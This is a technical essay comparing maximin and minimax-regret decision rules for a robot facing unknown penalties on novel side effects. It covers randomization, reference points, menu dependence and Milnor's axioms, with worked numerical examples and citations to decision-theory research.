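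The remaining exception arises when information links the weights. If the ten novel effects of the route worth 15 are all kinds of damage to one floor, and the owner says replacing the whole floor would cost 12, the penalties cannot add up to more than 12. The worst case is then a net value of 3, so the robot takes the route.

Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, study a more general way to link unknown quantities. They note that many robust planners assume the worst case can occur in every state at once, which rarely happens in practice. In a model that Mannor, Mebel and Xu named "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", each unknown has a normal value, and at most k of them can differ from it. If each of the ten effects normally has a penalty of 1 but could have one of 2, the total is at most 10 +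 k. The robot then takes the route if k is 4 or less.

Such a limit can also make it worthwhile to toss a coin. Suppose the robot can cross either of two unfamiliar surfaces, each worth 10 if harmless and −5 if harmful, and at most one of them is harmful. The robot won't commit to either surface, because its worst case would be −5. But it will cross if it can choose the surface by tossing a fair coin, because its average is then at least 2.5. Wu and colleagues give a similar example. They also prove that finding the best plan without randomization is NP-hard, even when only one reward can depart from its normal value and the process has just two steps.

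For novel features, someone still has to supply the normal penalties and the number k.

### When every plan has the same worst case

A maximin robot does nothing only if the null policy has a better worst case than every other plan. Maximin cannot rank the plans if one hypothesis makes them all equally bad and no other hypothesis is worse for any of them, as with the unsolvable maze.

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, which studies agents that prepare for the worst possible prior. In their setup, nature chooses the prior and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If nothing restricts the choice, nature can pick a prior under which every reward is 0, so every policy gets the lowest possible score. They call such solutions "absurd" and study regret instead.

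The same thing could happen in the shortcut example if the designer added the possibility of a building fire that would make every plan worth −100, whatever the surface is like. Crossing, staying and taking the detour would then have the same worst case, so maximin would no longer favor the detour. The robot could break the tie by comparing the next-worst cases, but this is an additional rule.

Unlimited penalties can also make maximin useless for choosing. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) note in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that if a new policy and the status quo could both be arbitrarily bad, every decision rule typically satisfies maximin. So when penalties have no upper limit, the robot rejects every plan with a novel effect if doing nothing is certain to be harmless, but maximin permits any plan if doing nothing could also be arbitrarily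 bad and no other plan is safe.

### Savage's charge of extreme pessimism

Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, quotes Savage's 1951 description of maximin as "ultra-pessimistic". Savage also wrote that "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested". The main complaint was that someone who follows maximin may ignore evidence, however informative.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of a person who is about to use a ladder and realizes that it may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under maximin, the person throws the ladder away, which may seem reasonable. But the person would do the same after any number of tests had shown that the ladder was probably sound.

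The reason is the same as for the robot that ignored its sensor. If a test has any chance of error, the worst case from following it is worse than the certain loss of 1 from throwing the ladder away.

Savage discusses another example, from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, in which a person watches a coin land many times and then predicts the next toss by stating a number q between 0 and 1. The person pays a fine of (1 − q)² for heads or q² for tails. Under maximin, the person always says one half, even after 1,000 heads in a row. The fine is then exactly 1/4 whatever the coin is like, and if the coin is fair, every other answer has a higher average fine. The possibility of a fair coin therefore determines the choice, however strong the evidence against it.

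Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that this problem is common. They consider a planner who sees noisy data and then chooses between the status quo and a new policy. Ignoring the data and always keeping the status quo satisfies maximin if the worst result of the status quo is just as bad when the planner considers only the cases in which the new policy is no better.

For a robot at the shortcut, staying is always worth 0, so the condition holds as soon as the largest possible penalty reaches 10. The condition can fail if doing nothing is harmful. Suppose the patient may or may not need the medicine urgently, and staying is worth −20 if the need is urgent and 0 otherwise. If w is at most 15, crossing is worth at least −5, which is better than staying in every urgent case, so the condition fails and the robot crosses. But if w could be as high as 50, crossing is worse than staying in some urgent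 cases. The condition then holds again, and the robot may stay put whatever its sensors indicate.

Wald's defense, which Manski quotes, was that maximin seems reasonable when the decision maker has no prior or does not know it. This explains why someone might start with maximin, but not why they should ignore a test.

A better reply is that maximin's pessimism comes from the uncertainty set. The ladder's owner keeps throwing away sound ladders because "defective" stays in the set however many tests a ladder passes. If the owner removed hypotheses that the evidence had almost ruled out, they could use the ladder under maximin.

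The same applies to Manski's example of a medical trial. Suppose the existing treatment cures half of all patients, and a new one cures 990 of the 1,000 people in a trial. A maximin planner who regards every cure rate as possible will never adopt the new treatment, because any rule that sometimes adopts it might adopt it when it is worse. A planner who considers only the cure rates that fit the trial reasonably well will adopt it.

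This reply requires the planner to have a standard for deciding when the evidence has almost ruled out a hypothesis, and any such standard relies on probabilities. The guarantee also holds only if none of the discarded hypotheses is true. The robot has no data that could rule out heavy penalties for a novel feature, though a reliable answer from someone who knows the surface could.

Defenders of maximin can also point out that other rules ignore some evidence. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, discusses the statistician Giovanni Parmigiani's claim that minimax regret has the same flaw, because an agent using it would never pay for some relevant experiments. Sadler replies that this is also true of an agent that maximizes expected utility. For example, a robot that sees only a 1% chance of a penalty of 15 would not pay for a sensor that is right 60% of the time, because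 a warning would raise the chance to only about 1.5% and the robot would cross anyway.

Sadler nevertheless finds that in some problems no experiment has any value under maximin, whereas it is always possible to devise one that has value under minimax regret. In the shortcut example without the detour, even a perfect sensor would leave the maximin robot's worst case at 0, because the robot would stay put if it learned that the surface was harmful. The sensor is therefore worth nothing to it. To a robot that commits to one plan under minimax regret, the sensor is worth up to 5, which is the robot's largest regret without it.

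## What minimax regret recommends as the range of penalties widens

As the range of possible penalties widens, minimax regret sometimes leads the robot in the shortcut example to avoid the surface and sometimes makes it reckless. When the penalty is limited to 15, the robot crosses the surface under minimax regret but not under maximin. Results like this have given minimax regret a reputation for correcting excessive caution. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), for example, write in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that it yields "less conservative solutions" than maximin. But a limit of 15 is low for a penalty that training leaves completely open.

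### The midpoint rule

Suppose acting gains g and changes one novel feature by one unit, at a penalty w between a and b, while doing nothing is worth 0. Acting is better for every possible w if g is above b, and doing nothing is better for every possible w if g is below a, so maximin and minimax regret can disagree only when g lies between a and b.

In that case, the largest regret from acting occurs at w = b, where acting is worth g − b and doing nothing is worth 0. The regret is b − g. The largest regret from doing nothing occurs at w = a, where acting would have been worth g − a. The robot therefore acts if b − g is less than g − a, or equivalently if

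g > (a + b) / 2

If acting changes the feature by c units, minimax regret recommends acting only when the gain exceeds c times the midpoint of the penalty range.

Under maximin, the gain has to exceed b itself. If the effect can do harm but no good, a is 0 and the midpoint is half of b, so the robot tolerates a b twice as high under minimax regret as under maximin. With a gain of 10, it crosses for any b below 20 instead of 10. If the effect might also do good, this threshold rises further under minimax regret but stays at 10 under maximin. For example, if a is −1,000, the robot using minimax regret crosses for any b below 1,020.

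*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule for a planner who decides who should receive a treatment such as job training. The planner has only past records, and people who chose training may differ from the rest in ways the records don't show, so the data give a range for the effect of training instead of a single figure. If the planner must treat everyone of a given type alike, minimax regret recommends training when the midpoint of the range is above 0. A planner who maximizes the worst-case improvement over an existing policy keeps that policy whenever the range includes 0.

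In Manski's version, both options can have uncertain values, and the planner picks the one with the higher midpoint. Suppose the robot is carrying medicine, and staying put is worth between −20 and 0. If w is between 0 and b, crossing is worth between 10 − b and 10. Crossing has the higher midpoint if b is below 40, and the better worst case if b is below 30.

### The weighted coin

The reasoning behind the 2/3 chance of crossing carries over to any range. If p is the probability of acting, setting the regret at w = b, which is p(b − g), equal to the regret at w = a, which is (1 − p)(g − a), gives

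p = (g − a) / (b − a)

largest regret = (b − g)(g − a) / (b − a)

Randomizing can't reduce the largest regret by more than half. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Mastin, Jaillet and Chin, 2014) proves this for any problem in which a plan is a set of items and each item's cost has its own range. In the two-plan case, the reduction is exactly half when g is at the midpoint, where the robot tosses a fair coin. The reduction shrinks as g approaches either end.

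### From a mild range to no limits at all

The table applies these formulas to the shortcut without the detour, where g is 10. Under maximin, the robot would stay put in every row.

| Range of w | Largest regret from crossing | Largest regret from staying | Choice of one plan | Chance of crossing with a coin | Largest regret with a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 5 | 10 | Cross | 66.7% | 3.3 |
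| 0 to 1,000 | 990 | 10 | Stay | 1% | 9.9 |
| −15 to 15 | 5 | 25 | Cross | 83.3% | 4.2 |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 990 | 1,010 | Cross | 50.5% | 500 |

When the penalty can reach 1,000 and no benefit is possible, the midpoint is 500, far more than the gain of 10. The robot therefore stays put or, if it can choose at random, crosses one time in a hundred. With a limit of a million, it would cross one time in 100,000. With no upper limit, any chance of crossing brings infinite regret, while staying brings a regret of only 10, so the robot refuses to act, just as it does under maximin. When only the harm is unlimited, minimax regret still leads to refusal, but refusal begins at a higher limit than under maximin.

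The last row has the opposite problem. A range that extends equally far above and below 0 has a midpoint of 0, however wide it is, so the robot acts whenever the gain is positive. This is default-allow, because the robot behaves as though the new effect had no penalty. A designer who knows nothing about an effect might naturally choose such a range, since the training data don't determine even the sign of w. Yet with a range of −1,000 to 1,000, a robot would drive across lava to save a single step. Minimax regret gives the possible loss of 1,000 from crossing the same weight as the possible benefit of 1,000 missed by not crossing.

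Allowing the robot to randomize makes this worse. As a symmetric range of penalties widens, the probability of acting approaches one half, and the task reward has little effect on it. Suppose crossing wastes time and has a task reward of −10. A robot that must commit to one plan would stay put. If it could randomize and the penalties ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, it would cross 49.5% of the time because the unfamiliar surface might turn out to be very good.

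Slight changes to a wide range can also reverse the choice. With a gain of 10, the robot crosses if the range is −1,000 to 1,019 but stays if it is −1,000 to 1,021. If the largest benefit is half the largest harm (−500 to 1,000), the midpoint is 250 and the robot stays. If the largest benefit is twice the largest harm (−1,000 to 500), the midpoint is −250 and the robot would give up almost 250 of task reward to bring the effect about. Once both limits are large, their ratio determines the choice, and there is little basis for choosing that ratio when nobody has seen the effect.

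If neither harm nor benefit has a limit, crossing, staying, and every weighted coin flip between them have infinite regret, so minimax regret gives no guidance. The robot can still discard a plan that is worse than another under every weight, such as a slower route over the same surface that is worth 8 − w instead of 10 − w, but this requires a separate principle. Regan and Boutilier assume that the set of possible rewards is bounded. Without this assumption, there may be no finite δ that satisfies the conditions of their linear program. The maximin results for unknown rewards in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* also assume a bounded set.

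This can happen even when a plan involves little of the novel effect. Manski makes a similar point about missing data. Suppose a hospital lost track of 1% of its patients, and 70% of the rest recovered. The overall recovery rate must be between 69.3% and 70.3%, because each missing patient either recovered or didn't. If the outcome were instead a quantity with no limits, the missing 1% could make the overall average any number. Similarly, a 1% chance of an effect with unlimited weight is enough to make a plan's value completely uncertain.

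### Several novel features

When each weight has its own range, the planner can calculate a plan's largest regret by comparing it with each rival. Let eᵢ be the amount by which plan π changes feature i more than its rival π′ does, or 0 if it doesn't. Let dᵢ be the amount by which the rival changes the feature more than π does, or 0 if it doesn't. Then

largest regret of π = maximum over π′ of [R(π′) − R(π) + b₁e₁ + … + bₙeₙ − a₁d₁ − … − aₙdₙ]

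The adversary sets each weight at its upper limit if π causes more of that effect than the rival plan does, and at its lower limit if the rival causes more. Any change that both plans cause cancels out. Mastin and colleagues give the corresponding formula for plans that are sets of items.

With only two plans, the formula reduces to the midpoint rule, and the robot acts if the gain exceeds the sum of the midpoints, each multiplied by the amount of change. Consider the route worth 15 with ten novel effects, each with a penalty between 0 and 2. The robot refused it under maximin but takes it now, because the midpoints add up to 10. As with maximin, the choice depends on how finely the designer divides up the damage. For a gain of 10, the robot crosses a floor if the damage has a single penalty between 0 and 15, but not if scratches, stains and dents each have that range, because the midpoints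 then add up to 22.5.

With more than two plans, the plan that is best when each penalty is at the midpoint of its range may not be the one with the lowest maximum regret. Suppose the robot has two errands across the same surface, each worth 8, and each crossing has the same unknown penalty between 0 and 15.

| Plan | Value if w = 7.5 | Regret if w = 0 | Regret if w = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errands | 0 | 16 | 0 |
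| One errand | 0.5 | 8 | 7 |
| Both errands | 1 | 0 | 14 |

The midpoint favors both errands, but minimax regret favors one, which is a way of hedging without a coin.

The midpoint plan is nevertheless a good approximation. Mastin and colleagues give a new proof that its largest regret is at most twice the smallest achievable. In the example, its largest regret is 14 and the smallest achievable is 8. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) reports that, in tests on randomly generated road networks with a range for each road's length, the midpoint route was often the best one or close to it. *Min-Max Regret Problems with Ellipsoidal Uncertainty Sets* (2016) contains a proof that the midpoint plan is exactly right when the planner can take or leave each item freely and the uncertainty set is symmetric along each axis.

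This is convenient for computation, since an ordinary planner can find the midpoint plan. It is also a warning, because if every range is symmetric around 0, the midpoint plan is default-allow, which ignores all the novel effects. Its maximum regret is then at most twice that of the best possible plan.

### Where credible limits could come from

Everything therefore depends on a and b, which the designer has to get from somewhere other than the robot's training.

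Limits on the unknown penalties can come from experience with known effects. Jin and colleagues need a limit on how strongly an unrecorded factor could have influenced who received a treatment. They leave out each recorded factor in turn, see how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and assume that the unrecorded factor matters about as much. A robot's designer could do something similar by treating each familiar kind of damage as if it were new and checking whether limits based on the others would have covered it. If the learned penalties are 1 for mud, 2 for noise, 3 for scratches and 40 for broken glass, limits based on the first three would have been far too low for broken glass.

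The limits don't always have to be precise. Jin and colleagues applied a worst-case rule to Head Start, an American preschool program, and varied the assumed influence of unrecorded factors. When they assumed some influence, the rule assigned 5.1% of children to the program at most settings and 7.6% at the highest settings. In the shortcut example, if the effect cannot be beneficial, the designer only needs to know whether b is above or below 20.

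A second source is similarity. In *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, Qiu and Stoye (2026) consider a Colombian program that pays for college if a student's test score and a measure of family wealth are each past a cutoff. The data show how much the subsidy helps students at the cutoff. A government that wants to raise the required score also needs to know how much the subsidy helps students who score somewhat above the old cutoff. Qiu and Stoye assume that the effect can change by at most a fixed amount per point of test score, but admit that their choices of this amount are ad hoc.

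The best estimate is that raising the required score would cause a net harm of about $6,400 per affected student. For a small increase, minimax regret recommends leaving the score alone. For the largest increase and the loosest assumption, the estimate could be wrong by about $12,200 in either direction. The rule then recommends raising the score with a probability of 24%, so the added uncertainty makes a planner who follows it more likely to do something that is probably harmful.

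A robot that used similarity in this way would have a related problem. Suppose a familiar floor has a penalty of 2, and the designer assumes that the penalty w changes by at most 3 per unit of difference in hardness. For a surface that differs by 4 units, w is between −10 and 14. For one that differs by 400 units, w is between −1,198 and 1,202. The midpoint is 2 in both cases, so a robot that must commit to one plan treats both surfaces like the familiar floor. To make the robot more careful about stranger surfaces, the designer needs evidence that the range should not extend equally in both directions. For example, if damage to a floor is never welcome, the lower limit in the second case rises to 0, the midpoint moves to 601, and the robot stays.

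Knowing a cap on the total amount at stake also helps here, as it does under maximin. If replacing a floor costs 15, the robot with three separate penalties crosses after all, because its largest regret from crossing falls from 35 to 5 while its regret from staying is still 10. Replacement cost can provide a cap for things that have a price, but not for an injury or a family heirloom.

Finally, people can state limits directly. For someone who finds it hard to put a number on some damage, Regan and Boutilier recommend a question called a standard gamble. The person compares the damage with a gamble between a better outcome and a worse one, and the odds at which the two seem equally good show where the damage falls between those outcomes. The person must already have settled the value of the worse outcome, so the method can only narrow a range that is already finite.

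Several sources together can narrow the range more than any one alone. If one expert is sure that w is between 0 and 15, another is sure that it is between −5 and 8, and both are right, then w must be between 0 and 8. Crossing for a gain of 10 is then safe under either rule. But if either expert is wrong, the combined range may exclude the true penalty. Stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." Wide limits are easier to believe, but under minimax regret they lead to either refusal or indifference to the new effect, depending on their midpoint.

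### Whether a coin should decide on permanent damage

The weighted coin avoids some of the abrupt reversals because the probability of crossing changes gradually with the limits. Mastin and colleagues also think randomizing is likely the more appropriate model for many applications without a real adversary. A robot that commits to one plan prepares for an adversary who sees the plan and then picks the worst penalty, but real penalties don't depend on the robot's choice. However, whatever the true penalty is, the coin's average result lies between the results of crossing and staying, so one of those plans would have been at least as good.

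Qiu and Stoye describe randomization as a "maybe controversial feature" of minimax regret. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that randomizing leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be hard to explain to practitioners in fields such as medicine. Lutz and colleagues exclude randomized policies, mainly to keep their calculations manageable, and still get very low regret in their tests. However, they can prepare several policies and choose one once they know the real environment, which a robot that has to act without knowing w can't do.

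The case for a coin is weakest when the effect is severe and permanent. With a penalty between 0 and 1,000, the coin reduces the largest regret, averaged over tosses, from 10 to 9.9, but it adds a 1% chance of crossing, which could leave the robot 990 worse off than staying. Mastin and colleagues acknowledge that randomizing means tolerating more variable results, and they suggest minimizing the average regret subject to a cap on the regret of each plan the coin might select. With a cap of 100, the robot still randomizes when the range is 0 to 15, but it stays put when the range is 0 to 1,000. When the range is −1,000 to 1,000, neither plan meets the cap.

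Randomizing makes more sense when the robot can spread its choices over many separate things. Manski defends dividing a population between two treatments as a way to avoid "putting all eggs in one basket". A cleaning company could likewise try a new method on two thirds of its floors, and if the method proved harmful, the other third would be intact. The last specimen of a rare plant can't be divided. A robot that passes it 100 times, with a 1% chance of driving over it each time, has a 63% chance of crushing it.

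## How the reference point, the menu and the scale change the answer

In the shortcut example, staying put is worth 0 under every penalty, the robot has two or three plans, and the penalty is in the same units as the task reward. Changing any one of these modelling choices can reverse the robot's decision, even when nobody has learned anything new about the surface.

### Counting damage or counting what remains

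So far, the novel feature has been the number of damaged patches of the surface, so crossing is worth 10 − w and staying is worth 0. Another designer might count undamaged patches instead, each worth w. Crossing then leaves none and is worth 10, while staying leaves one and is worth w.

The two designers agree about the surface, since crossing is better than staying by 10 − w whichever way they count. But under maximin, a robot that counts undamaged patches crosses, because its worst case is now 10 if it crosses and 0 if it stays. It would cross even if w could be a million, since the worst case for staying is that the patch is worthless.

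Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe in an appendix how a maximin robot may switch plans if a designer adds the same constant to a feature for every plan, while a robot that maximizes its expected reward keeps its plan. Suppose the robot has two actions, and the designer shifts the features so that one action has a value of 0 for all of them. That action is then worth 0 under every weight assignment, so the maximin robot takes the other action only if it is better under every one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this clearly undesirable because the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary.

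People who plan for the worst case have the same difficulty. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) discusses how much electricity generating capacity Britain should build when homes may or may not switch to hydrogen heating. If they switch, somebody has to pay for hydrogen infrastructure, however many power stations the country builds. A planner who minimizes the worst-case total cost would count that expense. If it made the hydrogen future the most expensive under every plan, the planner would choose the capacity that suits that future and ignore the others.

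### Three reference points

A robot can avoid depending on an arbitrary zero by measuring every plan against a reference value, which may vary with w:

choose π to maximize the minimum over w in W of [V(π, w) − ref(w)]

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references:

- **The starting state.** The robot sets the features of its starting state to 0, so staying there is worth 0 under all weights.
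- **The training average.** The robot subtracts the average features of its behavior in training, so behaving as it did in training is worth 0.
- **The log of the normalizing constant.** For each w, the robot adds up exp(reward) over every path it could take and subtracts the logarithm of the total.

Using the starting state or the training average as the reference point can lead to opposite choices. Suppose someone sets the robot down on the unfamiliar surface, and w could be anything from −15 to 15. Measured from the starting state, staying is worth 0 and leaving is worth w, which could be as low as −15, so the robot stays. Measured from the training average, leaving is worth 0 because the robot never touched such a surface in training. Staying is worth −w, which could also be as low as −15, so the robot leaves.

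Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the training average did best in their preliminary tests because the test maps resembled the training maps. Despite the lava, the robot could usually find a path similar to the ones it had taken in training. They expect the right reference point to depend on the situation. The training average might work badly for a robot in a building with no familiar ground.

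### Regret as a moving reference point

If ref(w) is the value of the best available plan under w, the expression in brackets is the negative of the plan's regret, so maximizing its minimum is the same as minimizing the largest regret. Minimax regret is therefore maximin with the reference point set to the value of the best available plan for each w.

The plan chosen by minimax regret does not depend on where the designer sets zero. If a shift in the features adds k(w) to the value of every plan, it also adds k(w) to the value of the best plan, so each plan's regret stays the same. Whether the designer counts damaged or undamaged patches, the largest regret is 5 for crossing and 10 for staying, so the robot crosses.

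For a choice between doing nothing and a plan with a gain of g, the reference point determines which part of the penalty range the gain has to exceed:

| Reference point | The robot acts when |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | g is above b, the highest penalty |
| Acting | g is above a, the lowest penalty |
| The best plan for each w | g is above the midpoint of a and b |

The log of the normalizing constant is a softened version of the best plan's value. Suppose the robot can only cross or stay. At w = 0, the best plan is worth 10 and the log is log(exp(10) + exp(0)), or about 10.00005. At w = 15, the best plan is worth 0 and the log is about 0.007. The robot crosses, as it does under minimax regret.

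However, the sum counts every path, so adding similar paths can change the result. Suppose the robot has 1,000 equally good ways of staying put, such as waiting in slightly different spots. At w = 15 the reference rises to about 6.9, so crossing falls 11.9 short of it. Staying falls at most about 10.04 short, so the robot stays. Listing the same plan many times does not change ordinary regret.

Anderson and Zachary tested whether measuring from the best plan helps on average. They gave a planner three decisions and two equally likely scenarios, and drew all six costs at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was about 0.343 when the planner minimized the worst-case cost and 0.329 when the planner minimized the largest regret. Minimizing regret had this modest advantage when the scenarios were equally likely and had similar stakes, but a designer cannot assume either condition for a novel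 feature.

### Regret against a baseline

The reference can also be a policy that people already use. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) look for the policy whose smallest improvement over such a baseline, across all hypotheses in the uncertainty set, is as large as possible. Since the baseline's improvement over itself is always 0, the policy they choose is at least as good as the baseline under every hypothesis in the set.

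Suppose a hospital cart crosses the unfamiliar surface twice a day to make deliveries worth 10, and a robot could do the same job slightly faster with one crossing. If the unknown penalty per crossing, w, is between 0 and 15, the cart's plan is worth 10 − 2w and the robot's plan is worth 11 − w. The robot's plan is better by 1 + w, which is at least 1, so the robot replaces the cart. But a maximin planner that measures from doing nothing would stop the deliveries, because the robot's plan is worth −4 in the worst case.

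Petrik and colleagues contrast their method with a common test that accepts a new policy only if its worst case is at least as good as the baseline's best case. The robot's plan fails this test because its worst case, −4, is less than 10. The cart's own plan also fails, since its worst case is −20 and its best is 10. The test compares the robot's result on a fragile surface with the cart's result on a harmless one, although both cross the same surface.

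Choosing between plans at random can help here too. In one of their examples, one plan improves on the baseline by 1 under one hypothesis and by 0 under another, while a second plan does the reverse. Neither plan alone guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an average improvement of one half under either hypothesis.

Petrik and colleagues prove that maximizing the worst-case improvement over a baseline policy is NP-hard when the transition probabilities are unknown. If the effects of the baseline's actions are known exactly, the problem becomes ordinary maximin and is much easier to solve. When the environment is known and only the penalties w are unknown, the problem is no harder than maximin, because the baseline's value is linear in w. Ordinary maximin in the shortcut example is the special case in which the baseline is doing nothing.

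Comparing plans with a baseline also gives an answer when neither harm nor benefit has a limit, whereas minimax regret gives none. Only plans that cause exactly as much of each novel effect as the baseline then have a finite worst case, and the robot takes the best of these. But the guarantee is relative to the baseline, so a harmful baseline allows harmful plans. If w were really 1,000, the robot that replaced the cart would do 1,000 units of damage a day, and this would count as an improvement on the cart's 2,000.

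### When an unchosen option changes the choice

Minimax regret compares every plan with the best one available, so the plan it selects can depend on which others are on the menu. Suppose w is between 0 and 15, and the robot gets a third option, removing one existing patch of damage from the surface. The effort subtracts 4 and undoing one unit of damage adds w, so this option is worth w − 4.

| Plan | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = 15 | Regret if w = 0 | Regret if w = 15 | Largest regret |
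|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −5 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Remove a patch | −4 | 11 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Without the new option, the robot crosses. With it, the robot stays, although it doesn't remove the patch and has learned nothing about w. Under maximin, the robot stays in both cases. (If it could toss a weighted coin under minimax regret, it would never stay. It would remove a patch with probability 8/15 and add one by crossing otherwise.)

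An extra option can also lead a robot to take more risk. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) describes a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cupcake is broken, which the client will tolerate, or ten are. Continuing is worth 10,000 in the first case and −10,000 in the second, and going back is worth 0 in both. Checking the box before deciding is worth 5,001 and −4,999 respectively. Checking has the smallest maximum regret, 4,999, so the robot checks. If it gains a reckless option worth 20,000 or −20,000, the maximum regret from checking rises to 14,999 while that from continuing stays at 10,000, so the robot continues without checking.

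This is easy to exploit. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a plan is the only best one in at least one scenario, somebody can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitable alternative. For example, the robot takes the detour when it is available. Someone who wants it to cross can offer it a double load, worth 20 − 2w. The largest regret is then 10 for crossing, 14 for the double load, 16 for the detour and 20 for staying, so it crosses. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret in its yearly choice of network projects, and Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could influence such decisions through the projects they propose. Measuring from the median plan instead of the best one would block this trick, since one extreme option has less effect on the median.

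Minimax regret can also produce cycles when a planner compares plans two at a time. Suppose there are three possible kinds of surface. Plan A is worth 3 on all of them, plan B is worth 5, 2 and 2, and plan C is worth 4, 4 and 1. B beats A because B's largest regret is 1 and A's is 2. C beats B and A beats C by the same margin. Such cycles can't arise if each novel feature has its own range of penalties, because comparing any two plans then gives the same result as scoring them at the midpoints of those ranges. Cycles can arise when the weights are linked or the designer supplies a short list of cases.

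*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a similar example in which a player who minimizes regret is indifferent among three actions. When one of them becomes unavailable, the player strictly prefers one of the remaining two. No single ranking of the actions can fit both sets of preferences, whereas maximin always produces a single ranking.

### What each rule has to give up

John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) and his 1954 chapter of the same name set out conditions that a good rule for choosing without probabilities might meet. Some are uncontroversial. The ranking of plans should be complete and consistent, and it should not depend on the labels given to plans or hypotheses, or change abruptly when values change slightly. A plan that is better under every hypothesis should rank higher.

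The other conditions separate the rules:

| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a plan does not change the ranking of the others | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a constant to every plan's value under one hypothesis changes nothing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Listing a hypothesis twice changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No effect on extremes, so yes | No |
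| Tossing a coin between two equally good plans is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Milnor showed that none of the four rules meets every condition on the list, and that a different subset of the conditions singles out each rule. Suppes (1955) reports this result in a review of *Decision Processes*, the book that contains the 1954 chapter. A designer who wants the robot to ignore both unchosen options and arbitrary zero points can use only the equal-probability rule, and its probabilities depend on how finely the designer divides up the hypotheses.

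Anderson and Zachary prove a related result for rules based on regret. Changing the value of a third plan can raise or lower the best value under one hypothesis, which changes the regrets of the other two plans by the same amount. If these changes must never alter how the two plans rank, the ranking can depend only on the differences between their regrets. If the rule also responds smoothly to changes in regret and never favors a plan for having more regret, it must add up those differences with a fixed weight for each hypothesis. The weights work like probabilities, so the rule ranks plans by expected value.

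### Whether menu dependence is a defect

In a footnote in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2015), the economist Ken Binmore calls minimax regret a "non-starter" for a theory of rational decision because it depends on irrelevant alternatives. He does not argue the point further.

One reply is that only some options can affect the choice. In *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, Puppe and Schlag (2006) characterize minimax regret using several conditions, one of which is that adding a plan doesn't change the choice unless that plan would be the only best one under some hypothesis. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* uses a similar condition in its axioms for minimax regret. Under this condition, the option of removing a patch can affect the choice because it would be the best plan at w = 15, but a slower crossing worth 8 −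 w cannot, because the ordinary crossing is always better.

Adding an option that nobody should choose can't change which of the original plans minimax regret prefers, but it can under a rule that compares each plan with the worst available one. *Maximin Safety* (2015) proposes this rule, which Puppe and Schlag call maximin joy. A plan's score is its smallest lead over the worst plan, and the highest score wins. With only crossing and staying available, each is the worst plan for some w, so both score 0. If the robot could also cross slowly for 8 − w, that plan would be the worst at w = 15. Ordinary crossing would then score 2 because it would be better than slow crossing by 2, while staying would still score 0, so the robot would cross. Marketers call this a decoy effect, because the added option makes a similar one look better.

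Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats menu dependence as the behavioral sign that a decision maker perceives ambiguity. In the shortcut example, if the robot knew that w was 15 with probability one third and 0 otherwise, adding the option of removing a patch would raise the expected regret of crossing and of staying by the same amount, about 3.7, so their ranking would not change. Menu dependence appears only because the robot has no such probability. This explains why menu dependence arises, but it doesn't show that a robot without probabilities should behave this way.

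The more persuasive defense is that maximin depends on something that seems just as irrelevant. Suppose there is an even chance that a contractor will close the corridor before the robot arrives and repair one patch of damage, which is worth w. The robot's plan makes no difference in that case. Planning to cross is worth half of 10 − w plus half of w, which is 5 whatever w is. Planning to stay is worth half of w, which could be as low as 0, so under maximin the robot plans to cross. If it then finds the corridor open, it recalculates and stays put.

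Minimax regret avoids this reversal because the contractor's work adds the same amount to both plans. Maximin here violates a condition that Puppe and Schlag call independence, which they note can be read as consistency over time. So under maximin the robot's choice can depend on events it cannot influence, and under minimax regret it can depend on options the robot will not take.

A designer can reduce menu dependence by fixing the comparison plans in advance. According to *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022), statisticians routinely calculate regret against a set of rules that includes one they can't use, an ideal rule that knows the true effect of the treatment. If the shortcut robot always measured regret against crossing and staying, adding the option of removing a patch would leave the regrets for crossing and staying at 5 and 10, and the robot would still cross. But the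 fixed list is another reference point that the designer has to justify, and it may suit one building better than another.

### Hypotheses in different units

Both rules compare values across hypotheses, so the units matter. Suppose a robot has to take one of two routes, and the designer's two hypotheses are that the owner cares most about speed and that the owner cares most about floors. Route A is worth 6 under the speed hypothesis and −2 under the floors hypothesis. Route B is worth −3 and 5, respectively. Under maximin, the robot takes route A because its worst value is −2, compared with −3 for route B. Under minimax regret, the robot also takes route A because its largest regret is 7, compared with 9 for route B.

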